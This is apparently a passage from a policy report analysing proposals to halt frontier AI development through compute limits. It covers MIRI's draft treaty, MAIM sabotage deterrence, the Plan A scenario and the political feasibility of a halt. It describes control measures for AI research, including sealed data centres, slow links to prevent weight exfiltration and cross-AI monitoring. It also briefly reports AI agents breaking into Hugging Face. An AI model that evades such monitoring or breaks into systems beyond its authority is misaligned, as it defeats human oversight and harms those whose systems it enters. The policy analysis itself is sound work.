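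A moratorium on new AI chips would stop the stock from growing, but this would take years to make much difference. It would not affect existing chips, so governments that feared the next training run would need to limit training as well. It would also hold back harmless uses of AI, which run on the same chips as dangerous ones.

In an online discussion of a plan by the AI Futures Project, one commenter argued that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could in many cases provide 15 to 30 years of extra time by themselves, even if algorithmic progress continued. The commenter gave no calculation, so this is best read as an informed guess. Another commenter replied that this was one of about five approaches that could compete with the published plan, which instead calls for building more chips under joint control.

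### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, proposed in 2025 to rely on deterrence instead of a treaty. They expect that if one country tries to dominate AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, first with spying and covert interference, then with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. If each government knows this, none has much reason to try. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

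Under this argument, a rival has reason to intervene whether or not alignment succeeds. If the country developing the AI loses control of it, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. The rival therefore does not need to judge how good the alignment research is, which is an advantage over a fallback that waits for proof that alignment has failed.

But deterrence mainly stops one country from getting ahead. If the United States and China advanced at the same pace, each confident in its own safety work, they might see no reason to attack each other, and both could build dangerous systems. An attack may also achieve less than expected, because destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere or the methods used to train them.

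Barnett and Scher describe a "Threat of Sabotage" as one of the four futures in MIRI's research agenda, and they think it carries a serious risk of war. Governments would have to guess how advanced a secret foreign project was and how much sabotage its owner would tolerate, and a wrong guess about either could start a conflict between nuclear powers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to reduce this risk by having governments announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see into them. They also want governments to track high-end chips to keep them from terrorists. These measures would require much of the cooperation and monitoring that a treaty would.

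The table compares these designs.

| Design | What it controls | Who holds the control | What triggers it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Narrow Path | Frontier training and forbidden capabilities | National regulators, then international bodies | Compute threshold, benchmark score or forbidden capability | At least 20 years |
| PauseAI | Training and release of large general models | An international agency | 10²⁵ FLOP, 10¹² parameters or a test score | Until developers can guarantee safety, possibly forever |
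| Keep the Future Human | Training and speed of inference | The US government, then licensing authorities | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second | No fixed end, but the US could lift its pause if others refuse |
| Compute Pause Button | Chips, their makers and their users | Regulators, with automatic limits in hardware | A compute cap that experts revise | Temporary, with no set length |
| Chip-production moratorium | New chips only | Governments that control the factories | A decision to stop production | As long as the factories stay closed |
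| Deterrence by sabotage | Rival AI projects | Each rival government | A bid for AI dominance | As long as the threat is believable |

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that later estimated the effect of Anthropic's training delay, published *AI 2040*, a scenario designed to keep both alignment research and the means to stop AI development. The group calls the scenario "Plan A" and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

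Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) is a sympathetic account by a writer who contributed to the scenario. In the plan, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, then use customer records and the visibility of large data centres to find existing ones. The scenario's team expects to locate about 98.5% of them. Nearly all chips go to data centres that both countries can audit, with monitoring equipment that would take one or two years to get ready.

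AI companies then continue to train models in those data centres, but only up to a ceiling on capability. The two governments raise the ceiling together from the early 2030s and stop in the mid-2030s, at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans. For several years after that, huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment. The plan does not assume that they are aligned. They stay in sealed data centres with connections so slow that smuggling out a model's weights would take decades, while AIs from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people.

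This is automated alignment research with the precautions that Scher and colleagues found missing from the companies' plans, and with no competitor about to overtake. The researchers could also accept what the team calls a safety tax, which is the efficiency lost by choosing a safer method. For example, both countries could ban models that reason in a form humans can't read, and use extra chips to make up for the lost performance.

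*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, argues that how the time is used matters more than how long a slowdown lasts. The co-author calls alignment "a very hard but solvable problem" and thinks a well-run five-year slowdown could reduce the risk more than a crude ten-year one. The essay puts the chance of a great future at 95% with ten years of Plan A carried out well, 50% with ten years of strict compute caps and no exceptions for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's estimates, and governments may not manage to carry out Plan A well. But the estimates directly challenge MIRI's design, which would stop researchers from studying the more capable models they eventually have to make safe.

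The same essay reports another team member's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 7% a year, and an agreement would have a one-in-four chance of lasting 20 years intact. The co-author considers this risk a reason to prefer Plan A to a complete shutdown. However, agreements may become less likely to fail the longer they last, and the AI Futures Project team has said in discussion that a shutdown "might even be better" than its own plan.

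Plan A is designed so that the United States and China would destroy their own chips if their agreement collapsed. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its new ones in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could defend its site after a collapse, so each would destroy its chips there before the other could seize them. Both would then rely on smaller stocks of chips agreed in advance. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes this as a version of MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction).

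If the destruction failed, the world would have far more chips than before and no agreement on how to use them. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the harm depends on how likely extinction would be without a plan. If it were already 99% likely, extra chips could hardly make things worse. If the risk were 10%, and a shortage of chips was what kept AI from rapidly improving itself, the extra chips could raise it substantially.

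Plan A addresses most of the criticism of alignment-first plans. It includes joint authority over the chips and a way to check them, and it does not depend on one company's restraint. It may also make stopping easier than a fallback held in reserve would, because governments have to act together to let development go further rather than to stop it. If alignment research went badly, either country could presumably refuse to raise the ceiling.

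This protection lasts only as long as the agreement does. After a breakdown, both countries would return to their reserve stocks of chips and could start racing again, with less compute but with whatever they had learned, which would be a lot because the plan makes AI research open. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wants companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights". The co-author estimates that full openness about research would give outsiders about 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions, but would also let secret projects use about 38% of all progress. Strict secrecy would cut that share to about 7% but leave outsiders with almost nothing to check.

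Another objection is that people still have to interpret the evidence that inspections produce. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that both countries would have to trust the inspectors, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes, and that many of the verification systems do not exist yet. If an audit found that a data centre had used 2% more computing time than its operator declared, somebody would have to decide whether this was a bookkeeping error or part of a secret training run. A wrong decision could hide a violation or destroy the agreement.

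The same difficulty affects the decision to raise the ceiling. The people judging whether the AIs are safe would be under pressure from companies that want better models and from voters who have been promised cures and income, and they would get much of their evidence from the AIs. Plan A describes possible failures like this, in which regulators defer to the companies or officials approve a safety argument because they want it to be true. Better monitoring would not prevent that, since the officials would already have the evidence. Letting independent researchers examine the same evidence and object in public would help, and this is one of the main reasons Plan A calls for so much openness.

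## How delay weakens a compute fallback

Most of these designs depend on two facts about AI today: training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, and most of those chips are in places that governments can find. Either fact could change while governments wait. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to undo. It rates progress in training methods and the creation of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of chips as difficult to reverse. But three of the five political obstacles, including governments' refusal to accept inspections, could change later. A government that waits for better politics may therefore lose technical advantages that it can't get back.

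### Algorithmic progress and the training limit

MIRI's draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but a fixed limit holds back less and less as methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a figure they take from Ho and colleagues (2024), whose data covers 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a run at the limit five years from now would match a run today of

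10²⁴ × 3⁵ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is about 60 times the compute that DeepSeek-R1 took.

To keep the same capabilities out of reach, governments would have to cut the limit to a third of its level each year. It would reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft's monitoring begins, after log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years. From then on, the agreement would have to ban runs that it currently doesn't monitor. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could by then reach in about two weeks a capability that would have taken them about four years at the start.

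The limit on unmonitored chips would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues expect home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring them would be wrong even if governments could do it.

Methods also improve before any agreement exists. Scher and colleagues proposed their limit in November 2025, so by their figure an equally strict limit in late 2026 would be about a third as high. If governments first imposed the limit in late 2030, it would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, already below the monitoring line.

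### How fast methods improve

Threefold a year is at the low end of recent estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho co-wrote, compared older models with newer ones that matched them using less compute. The compute needed fell by a median of about tenfold a year, with individual cases ranging from twofold to 400-fold. Ho reviewed the evidence again in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Ho's best guess was also tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold, but Ho said this estimate might change from day to day.

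*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025) found even faster progress. Scher tracked the smallest amount of training compute that models from 2023 to 2025 had used to reach each of several test scores. That amount fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. Results for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, so neither figure is very reliable, and Scher's own best guess is 20-fold. A commenter objected that developers may tune newer models to the tests, and that reasoning models gain some of their ability by computing for longer when they answer. The commenter still agreed that threefold was too low for what Scher was measuring.

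The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Time until the limit must drop below 10²² FLOP | Equivalent of the 16-chip limit after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 6.6 years | 8 chips |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues (2024), used by MIRI | 4.2 years | 5 chips |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess in 2026 | 2 years | 1 or 2 chips |
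| 20-fold | Scher's best guess | 1.5 years | Less than 1 chip |
| 60-fold | Scher's weighted average | 1.1 years | Less than 1 chip |

Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly developers can reproduce a capability that already exists. Catch-up can be especially fast because developers can use a large existing model to produce training material for a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Developers reaching a capability for the first time don't have this shortcut. The highest estimates therefore matter most if someone has already trained a dangerous model and others are trying to copy it. If a halt started before then, the slower progress at the frontier would matter more, and threefold might be close to that rate, although nobody can measure it directly.

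Falling AI prices reflect the cost of running finished models, whereas a training limit depends on the compute needed to train them. Scher cites Epoch AI's figures, which show the price of reaching a given benchmark score falling 9-, 40- and 900-fold a year at three levels of performance. Cheaper chips and competition between companies also lower these prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that after removing those two effects, efficiency improves about threefold a year. The match with MIRI's figure is a coincidence, because this estimate concerns running models rather than training them.

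A limit on compute may itself slow the improvement in methods. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Both changes help more in larger runs. Compared with an older design, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If future ideas work the same way, developers who must stay under 10²⁴ FLOP will gain less from them. But Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP from runs of at most 10¹⁸, and Ho thinks much of the measured progress comes from better training data, which may depend less on scale.

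### More chips in more places

By January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the total tripled during 2025. The capacity added each quarter was growing roughly sixfold a year in 2023, but Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

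Ownership of compute has become more concentrated over the same period. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that the share owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. This should help inspectors, who could account for most of the world's computing power by visiting the sites of five companies. But the other owners' 29% was more than four million H100-equivalents, probably over twice as many as they had a year earlier.

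An inspection system that misses a constant share of chips therefore misses more of them every year. Plan A expects inspections to find 98.5%. The missing 1.5% of the 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 would have been about 225,000. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, and another year at that rate would raise the number missed to nearly 600,000. These would be spread across more than one building, but a thousand of them together could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three weeks. Barnett adds that governments might make this worse by stockpiling chips if they expect a ban.

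Delay does help inspectors in one way. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so frontier projects need ever larger and more visible sites, although matching an older model takes smaller ones.

### From training to inference

A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett notes that a cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. The best models that anyone can download take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. So if a dangerous model already existed, governments would have to monitor small clusters as well as large data centres, and know what people were using them for.

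AI capabilities also depend increasingly on the compute used to run models, since reasoning models do better when they compute for longer. Scher cites a case in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, so the cost of running a model may not deter an attacker. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than its computing power.

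This would weaken a training limit less if the most dangerous uses needed so much inference that they could only run at large sites, which inspectors would already be monitoring. Barnett accepts that possibility, but governments could not rely on it without knowing which abilities a model gains from running longer.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI takes over AI research, methods could improve much faster than they have so far. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this with the number of chips and human researchers held fixed, which is roughly the situation under a moratorium on new chips that doesn't restrict research.

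In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if two things improve fast enough. AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks still done by people will slow progress. It also has to get more work out of each chip, because the same chips will have to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli compares growth in efficiency and in capability with growth in research effort. Each ratio has to exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. Efficiency has recently improved about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms is 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07, which barely exceeds the threshold. The ratio for capability is much higher, at 3.45. After allowing for the uncertainty in these figures, Tadepalli finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations.

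About half of these simulations show runaway progress without any new chips, though Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments and for training new models, which might slow progress. Ho leans towards thinking that such bottlenecks will be strong. Even so, the simulations make a halt that controls only chips look risky.

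Barnett counts a model that can automate AI research as dangerous even if it can't do great harm directly. A developer may be more willing to build such a model than one that can help design a weapon, because its danger may be less obvious. Once such a model exists, monitoring human researchers will no longer be enough.

### Why a failure may come too late

Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to halt AI development before anyone trains a dangerous system. A fallback triggered by the discovery that such a system is misaligned would halt development only after someone has trained it.

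Deleting the model would not solve the problem. Barnett explains that ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. A developer could secretly keep one, and because nobody has yet found a way to verify deletion, even an honest developer could not prove to a foreign government that no copies remained. Governments would have to monitor the developer indefinitely, and someone might have copied the weights before the monitoring began.

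Delay could also let other developers catch up. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best models with downloadable weights are about four months behind the best closed ones. The draft agreement's main text gives countries about as long to find and register their chips. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models that can run on a home computer have recently been a year or less behind the frontier. A halt could stop others from training an equivalent of the dangerous model only if it took effect before they finished.

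A compute fallback would be better timed if the failure appeared in a weaker model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without causing a catastrophe, and governments could have treated that as a reason to stop before the next generation of models. A fallback might therefore work if it were triggered by a warning sign in a model that people could still control. But Barnett thinks there may be no recognisable point of no return, since neither forecasts nor tests reliably show what a model can do. That is a good reason to set the trigger early, though it doesn't determine how early.

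Barnett and colleagues describe a plan they call "Last-minute Wake-up", in which governments delay until there is an emergency, respond to it, and then try to set up worldwide monitoring of chips. If the technology for checking what chips are doing isn't ready, governments may have to turn the chips off altogether. Barnett and colleagues therefore say governments must develop the machinery "before it is needed".

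Barnett's proposals for the present are much milder than a halt. Governments would find existing chips and require new ones to have location tracking that owners can't switch off. They would encourage small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying their own chips. They would also fund monitoring research and exchange information with rival governments. These measures would have drawbacks even if nobody used the off switch, but AI companies could keep training models.

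### Why MIRI wants to restrict research

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research. The first is that methods steadily improve. The second is that progress sometimes jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at once. A jump like that during a halt could make the limits too loose with almost no warning. The third is that somebody might find a different way to build AI that doesn't need large numbers of chips.

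Even imperfect restrictions could help a lot. If a ban cut research effort to 10% of its former level, the top of Scher's range, and progress slowed in proportion, the limit would take about 42 years to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, instead of 4.2. At Ho's faster rate, it would take 20 years instead of two. These figures are optimistic, because researchers often duplicate each other's work, so losing 90% of them would probably slow progress by less than 90%.

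Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions for any halt longer than a few months. That seems too strong for a halt that begins with a wide safety margin, since even at 60-fold a year the limit would take more than a year to reach the monitoring line. The claim may be right if AI is already doing most of the research, or if the limit is just below the dangerous level.

In an online discussion of Plan A, a critic objected to its lack of restrictions on publishing, arguing that if researchers can publish freely, someone will probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. A defender replied that the plan does try to slow algorithmic progress, by steering companies towards larger training runs and improvements that don't spread easily. The defender also thought that restricting what researchers may say to each other would make it harder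 for the public to judge the risks.

Restrictions may also be unworkable, because researchers can test many ideas on so few chips that inspectors couldn't find them. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a government might not let foreign inspectors into its classified programmes. MIRI hasn't settled which research would be illegal. Scher leaves the question out of a paper about enforcing the ban, and Barnett doesn't answer it either.

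Data makes the boundary especially hard to draw. If Ho is right that much of the progress comes from better training data, a ban on new algorithms would leave much of that progress untouched. A ban on better data would affect a whole industry, including companies that prepare material for harmless uses. It would be easier to enforce against these companies, which have customers and payrolls, than against a few people with an idea, but it would not be the narrow restriction that Scher and colleagues hope for.

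How strictly governments need to regulate research depends mostly on how far AI can progress without more compute. If most new ideas help only in large runs, controlling chips will prevent much of the progress, and governments can leave most research unregulated. If small experiments or better data are enough for progress, compute limits will fail without strict research rules, which will also be hardest to enforce in that case.

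### What happens when a halt ends

Another objection is that a halt could create an overhang, in which progress builds up and is then released all at once. Suppose the number of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year during a five-year halt, and training methods kept improving threefold a year. When the halt ended, there would be about 119 times as many chips, each 243 times as useful for training, so developers could suddenly have nearly 29,000 times as much effective compute. Without a halt, they would have reached the same point gradually and could have learned from the models in between.

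This example exaggerates the effect, because companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't train frontier models. But they would still want some chips to run existing models.

MIRI's draft is vulnerable to delay mainly because it restricts research but lets chip factories keep running. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that a country breaking the agreement could move quickly because the chips would still exist. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues chose to keep them so that people could go on using existing AI.

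A moratorium on new chips stops hardware from piling up, but ideas can still accumulate unless governments restrict research too. Barnett and colleagues think research limits would help but may not be needed to delay dangerous AI by decades. Tadepalli's simulations are a reason to doubt this if AI can do the research. A cap on compute alone, as in Aguirre's example, would let both chips and ideas build up.

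Plan A would leave fewer ideas unused, because development continues under a rising ceiling. But there would be far more chips, and progress could jump if the agreement collapsed and the two countries failed to destroy those chips. The company pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, too short for much to accumulate.

A halt that ends by agreement can end gradually. Governments could raise the training limit tenfold at a time and study the new models before each further step. They couldn't do this if the agreement broke down, but developers still couldn't immediately use every idea they had saved up. After years under a limit, they would first have to find out which ones worked at scale.

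## The reply that governments will never agree

A compute fallback is useless unless governments are willing to use it, and many people doubt they ever will be. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. The last two are reasons not to want a halt. Only the first has much to do with whether a halt is possible, and he doesn't explain the connection.

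The case is stronger than he makes it. A worldwide halt needs the United States and China to agree at the same time, so either can prevent it by refusing. Each would have to give up further progress in a technology it expects to bring wealth and military power, and let the other's inspectors into its data centres. Later leaders would have to keep the agreement too, perhaps for decades. If each government had a 30% chance of agreeing, independently of the other, both would agree only 9% of the time. If an agreement then had an even chance of lasting ten years, as a member of Plan A's team estimated for a slowdown, the chance of a ten-year halt would be below 5%.

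The 30% is invented, and the two decisions wouldn't be independent. Neither government wants to stop alone, so each is more likely to agree if it expects the other to. If China's agreement raised the American chance to 70%, the chance that both agree would be 21%, compared with 9% if the decisions were independent. That is still low for a plan meant to prevent extinction.

Leading American politicians share Amodei's worry about who builds AI first. According to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), President Trump answered the September calls for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, add that Trump thought winning would itself help with the risks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismisses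 those risks as overblown. Among policy writers, Dave Friedman comes closest to saying that governments will never agree. He argues that Plan A mistakes technical feasibility for political feasibility.

Johnson's objection applies to an American halt that China doesn't join, but MIRI doesn't propose that. Huang's applies to any halt, because a government that sees no danger has nothing to gain from stopping.

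### Not now, or never

MIRI agrees that governments currently lack the political will. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told Canadian MPs, "We certainly don't have the political will to do anything like that", in testimony published on openparliament.ca. Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. MIRI's request for an off switch starts from this fact, so the reply is not an objection to MIRI if it only describes the present.

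The claim that governments will never agree is much harder to support, since it covers future governments that may have seen far worse accidents than governments had seen by 2026. But the reply still holds if governments don't agree before somebody trains a dangerous system, which is quite plausible if somebody does so within a few years.

Even an unlikely agreement could be worth working for if it would prevent enough harm. The other two claims therefore don't establish that working for one wastes effort better spent on alignment, though people sometimes draw that conclusion from them.

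### What a government would give up

Scher and colleagues list most of the drawbacks of their agreement, but they think racing to superintelligence is worse. They say the agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking sensitive information, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse.

They would limit the lost benefits by letting people keep using existing models and by exempting activities such as medical technology. This would protect a program that reads X-rays, but it would do less for the benefits Amodei hopes for. Those depend on general systems becoming much better at research, and a halt is meant to prevent such systems. MIRI's main answer is therefore that the danger outweighs the loss. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough for leaders to act, and point out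 that governments adopt strict measures against risks hundreds of times less likely. That is a good argument about what leaders ought to do, but estimates of around 10% have been public since 2023 and leaders have not agreed to a halt.

MIRI's answer about the American lead is that anyone who built superintelligence would endanger everyone, including the country that built it. Whether a government accepts this depends on how likely it thinks a disaster is. Suppose winning the race is worth *G* if alignment works, losing everything costs *L*, and the chance of disaster is *p*. A government would rather that nobody built superintelligence than build it first if

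*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*, which means *p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

If the loss is ten times as large as the prize, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. A government with a lower estimate of the danger would keep racing even if its rival stopped, so it would be tempted to cheat on any agreement. A government with a higher estimate would be glad to stop if it could be sure its rival had stopped too, and inspections can help with that. Changing leaders' minds about the danger may therefore matter more than improving a treaty's terms.

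An American president would also be giving up only a small lead, which Scher and colleagues estimate at about six months. China would give up less because it is behind, and Americans might suspect that it had agreed for that reason.

To protect secrets, the draft agreement would let inspectors see training code and data only under supervision, with a record of what they looked at. Inspectors could not take storage devices away, and no government would get access to another country's models without the owner's permission. These rules would make it hard to steal a whole model or dataset, but they wouldn't stop an inspector from remembering a one-sentence training trick. Such tricks would be worth less commercially during a halt, since nobody could legally use them in a frontier training run, but they would be very useful to a country that planned to break the agreement.

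The monitoring would also affect people who had no part in the decision, and officials could misuse a system that tracks researchers and training runs. Scher and colleagues point out that the US government already carries out extensive surveillance, including of Americans, and restricts the publication of nuclear research. This shows that the monitoring is possible, but it will do little to reassure people who already dislike the surveillance. The paper addresses their concern more directly by suggesting safeguards, which are narrow legal powers, openness about how officials use them, and control by several countries.

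At first only the United States and China would have that control. They would have to agree on every decision, so neither could use it against the other. But they could agree to withhold chips from a third country in an unrelated dispute. Loosening the limits would also need consensus. Scher and colleagues count this as a strength because it helps the agreement withstand short-term pressure. But the same requirement would let either government prolong the halt after the danger had passed, to extract concessions from the other.

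MIRI answers that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, Scher and colleagues think perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Barnett and Scher add that an off switch with the same rules for every country would be harder to abuse than a halt imposed by one country that had won the race. But their own ratings put the risk of a lasting bad regime under a halt at medium, the same as in a world where governments leave AI companies mostly alone. They rate the risks of war, misuse and losing control of AI under a halt as low, so they expect a halt to do least about abuse of power.

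The other serious worry is that enforcement could lead to war, since the draft allows military strikes as a last resort. Scher and colleagues reply that an attack could aim only to prevent superintelligence and would have to stop once it had removed the threat. They add that the agreement's process for settling disputes should make attacks rare. Barnett and Scher think a race carries a greater risk of war than a halt. They are probably right if nearly every country joins. However, a government could not escape the danger by leaving, because the draft would still allow attacks on a former member that tried to build superintelligence. Small countries might join for that reason, but a nuclear power might see the provision as a threat and refuse.

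### What the polls and statements show

The American public is more worried than its leaders. In a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too quickly".

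The question was about pace, and someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a treaty, let alone Chinese inspectors in American data centres. People's reasons for their answers also vary. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a Minnesota truck driver whose main fear was that self-driving trucks would take his job. MIRI's draft explicitly exempts self-driving vehicles, so a halt might not protect his job.

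Other answers in the poll are more useful to the critics. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. If that holds, a president who chose a joint halt over the race might lose less political support than Trump and Johnson assume. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and people who distrust politicians on AI may not want to give them an off switch.

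The clearest public demand for a halt is a 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its conditions for lifting the ban are "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and strong public support. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures. The signatures show that a halt has committed supporters, but the signatories are not a representative sample of the public, and signing takes very little effort.

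"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026, asked for less, and its signatories had more to lose. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly endorses the request, also makes this point in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and describes the request as preparation for future coordination.

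Amodei thinks a halt is infeasible, but in the letter he asks for much of what MIRI wants governments to build to make one possible. A government that can check whether all large developers have slowed down can use much the same equipment to check whether they have all stopped.

### What governments have done

Congress has not passed a law that would halt AI development, though Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Amodei's much milder outline met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). If Congress won't pass rules for pacing American companies, it is unlikely to approve a worldwide halt soon.

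Support from the companies may not help much. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day at the start of December. But *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) had already reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and saw them as a political liability. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump asked in September when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and concluded that their warnings were "a hoax".

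David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called both Amodei's September proposal and the November outline "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. The suspicion is understandable, and it could also apply to a halt. Under MIRI's draft, Anthropic could keep selling its existing models while nobody else could train a better one. But Anthropic would also lose the growth its investors are paying for, so a halt would be a poor way for it to make money.

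The same administration has acted against AI companies when it feared a specific danger. In June 2026 it blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that it had to use export-control law because there was no law on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. These measures fell far short of a halt, since they were temporary and concerned who could use finished models. But a government that preferred to leave AI alone did intervene without waiting for Congress.

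Trump's diplomacy has also been more cautious than his speeches. He called the warnings a hoax in mid-September, but by the end of the month, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House had arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed going further with a "Manchester Compact" in which countries would agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

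The hotline, the proposed compact and the White House Accord are evidence that governments want to talk about the danger and hear about accidents, but none of them gives any government power over another country's chips. An off switch would require governments to accept limits on what they build, and neither the United States nor China has done that.

### What arms control has achieved

MIRI's best evidence that governments might change their minds is that rival states have given up dangerous technology before. The table lists the main examples from Scher and colleagues and from Barnett and Scher.

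| Agreement | What governments accepted | Why it is an imperfect model |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | The United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships | They all kept powerful navies |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons | Four countries outside it now have them |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | A ban on developing and producing biological weapons | It has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
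| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | The United States and Soviet Union banned most of a class of missiles | The United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer | The chemicals were far less valuable than AI |
| START, 1991 | The United States and Soviet Union each removed more than 4,000 nuclear warheads | Each could still deploy 6,000 |

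These agreements show that rival powers sometimes limit important technology. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do, and they still destroyed weapons they had already built. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in START's first few years to check that they had. Like MIRI's training limit, the warship and warhead limits were below existing levels.

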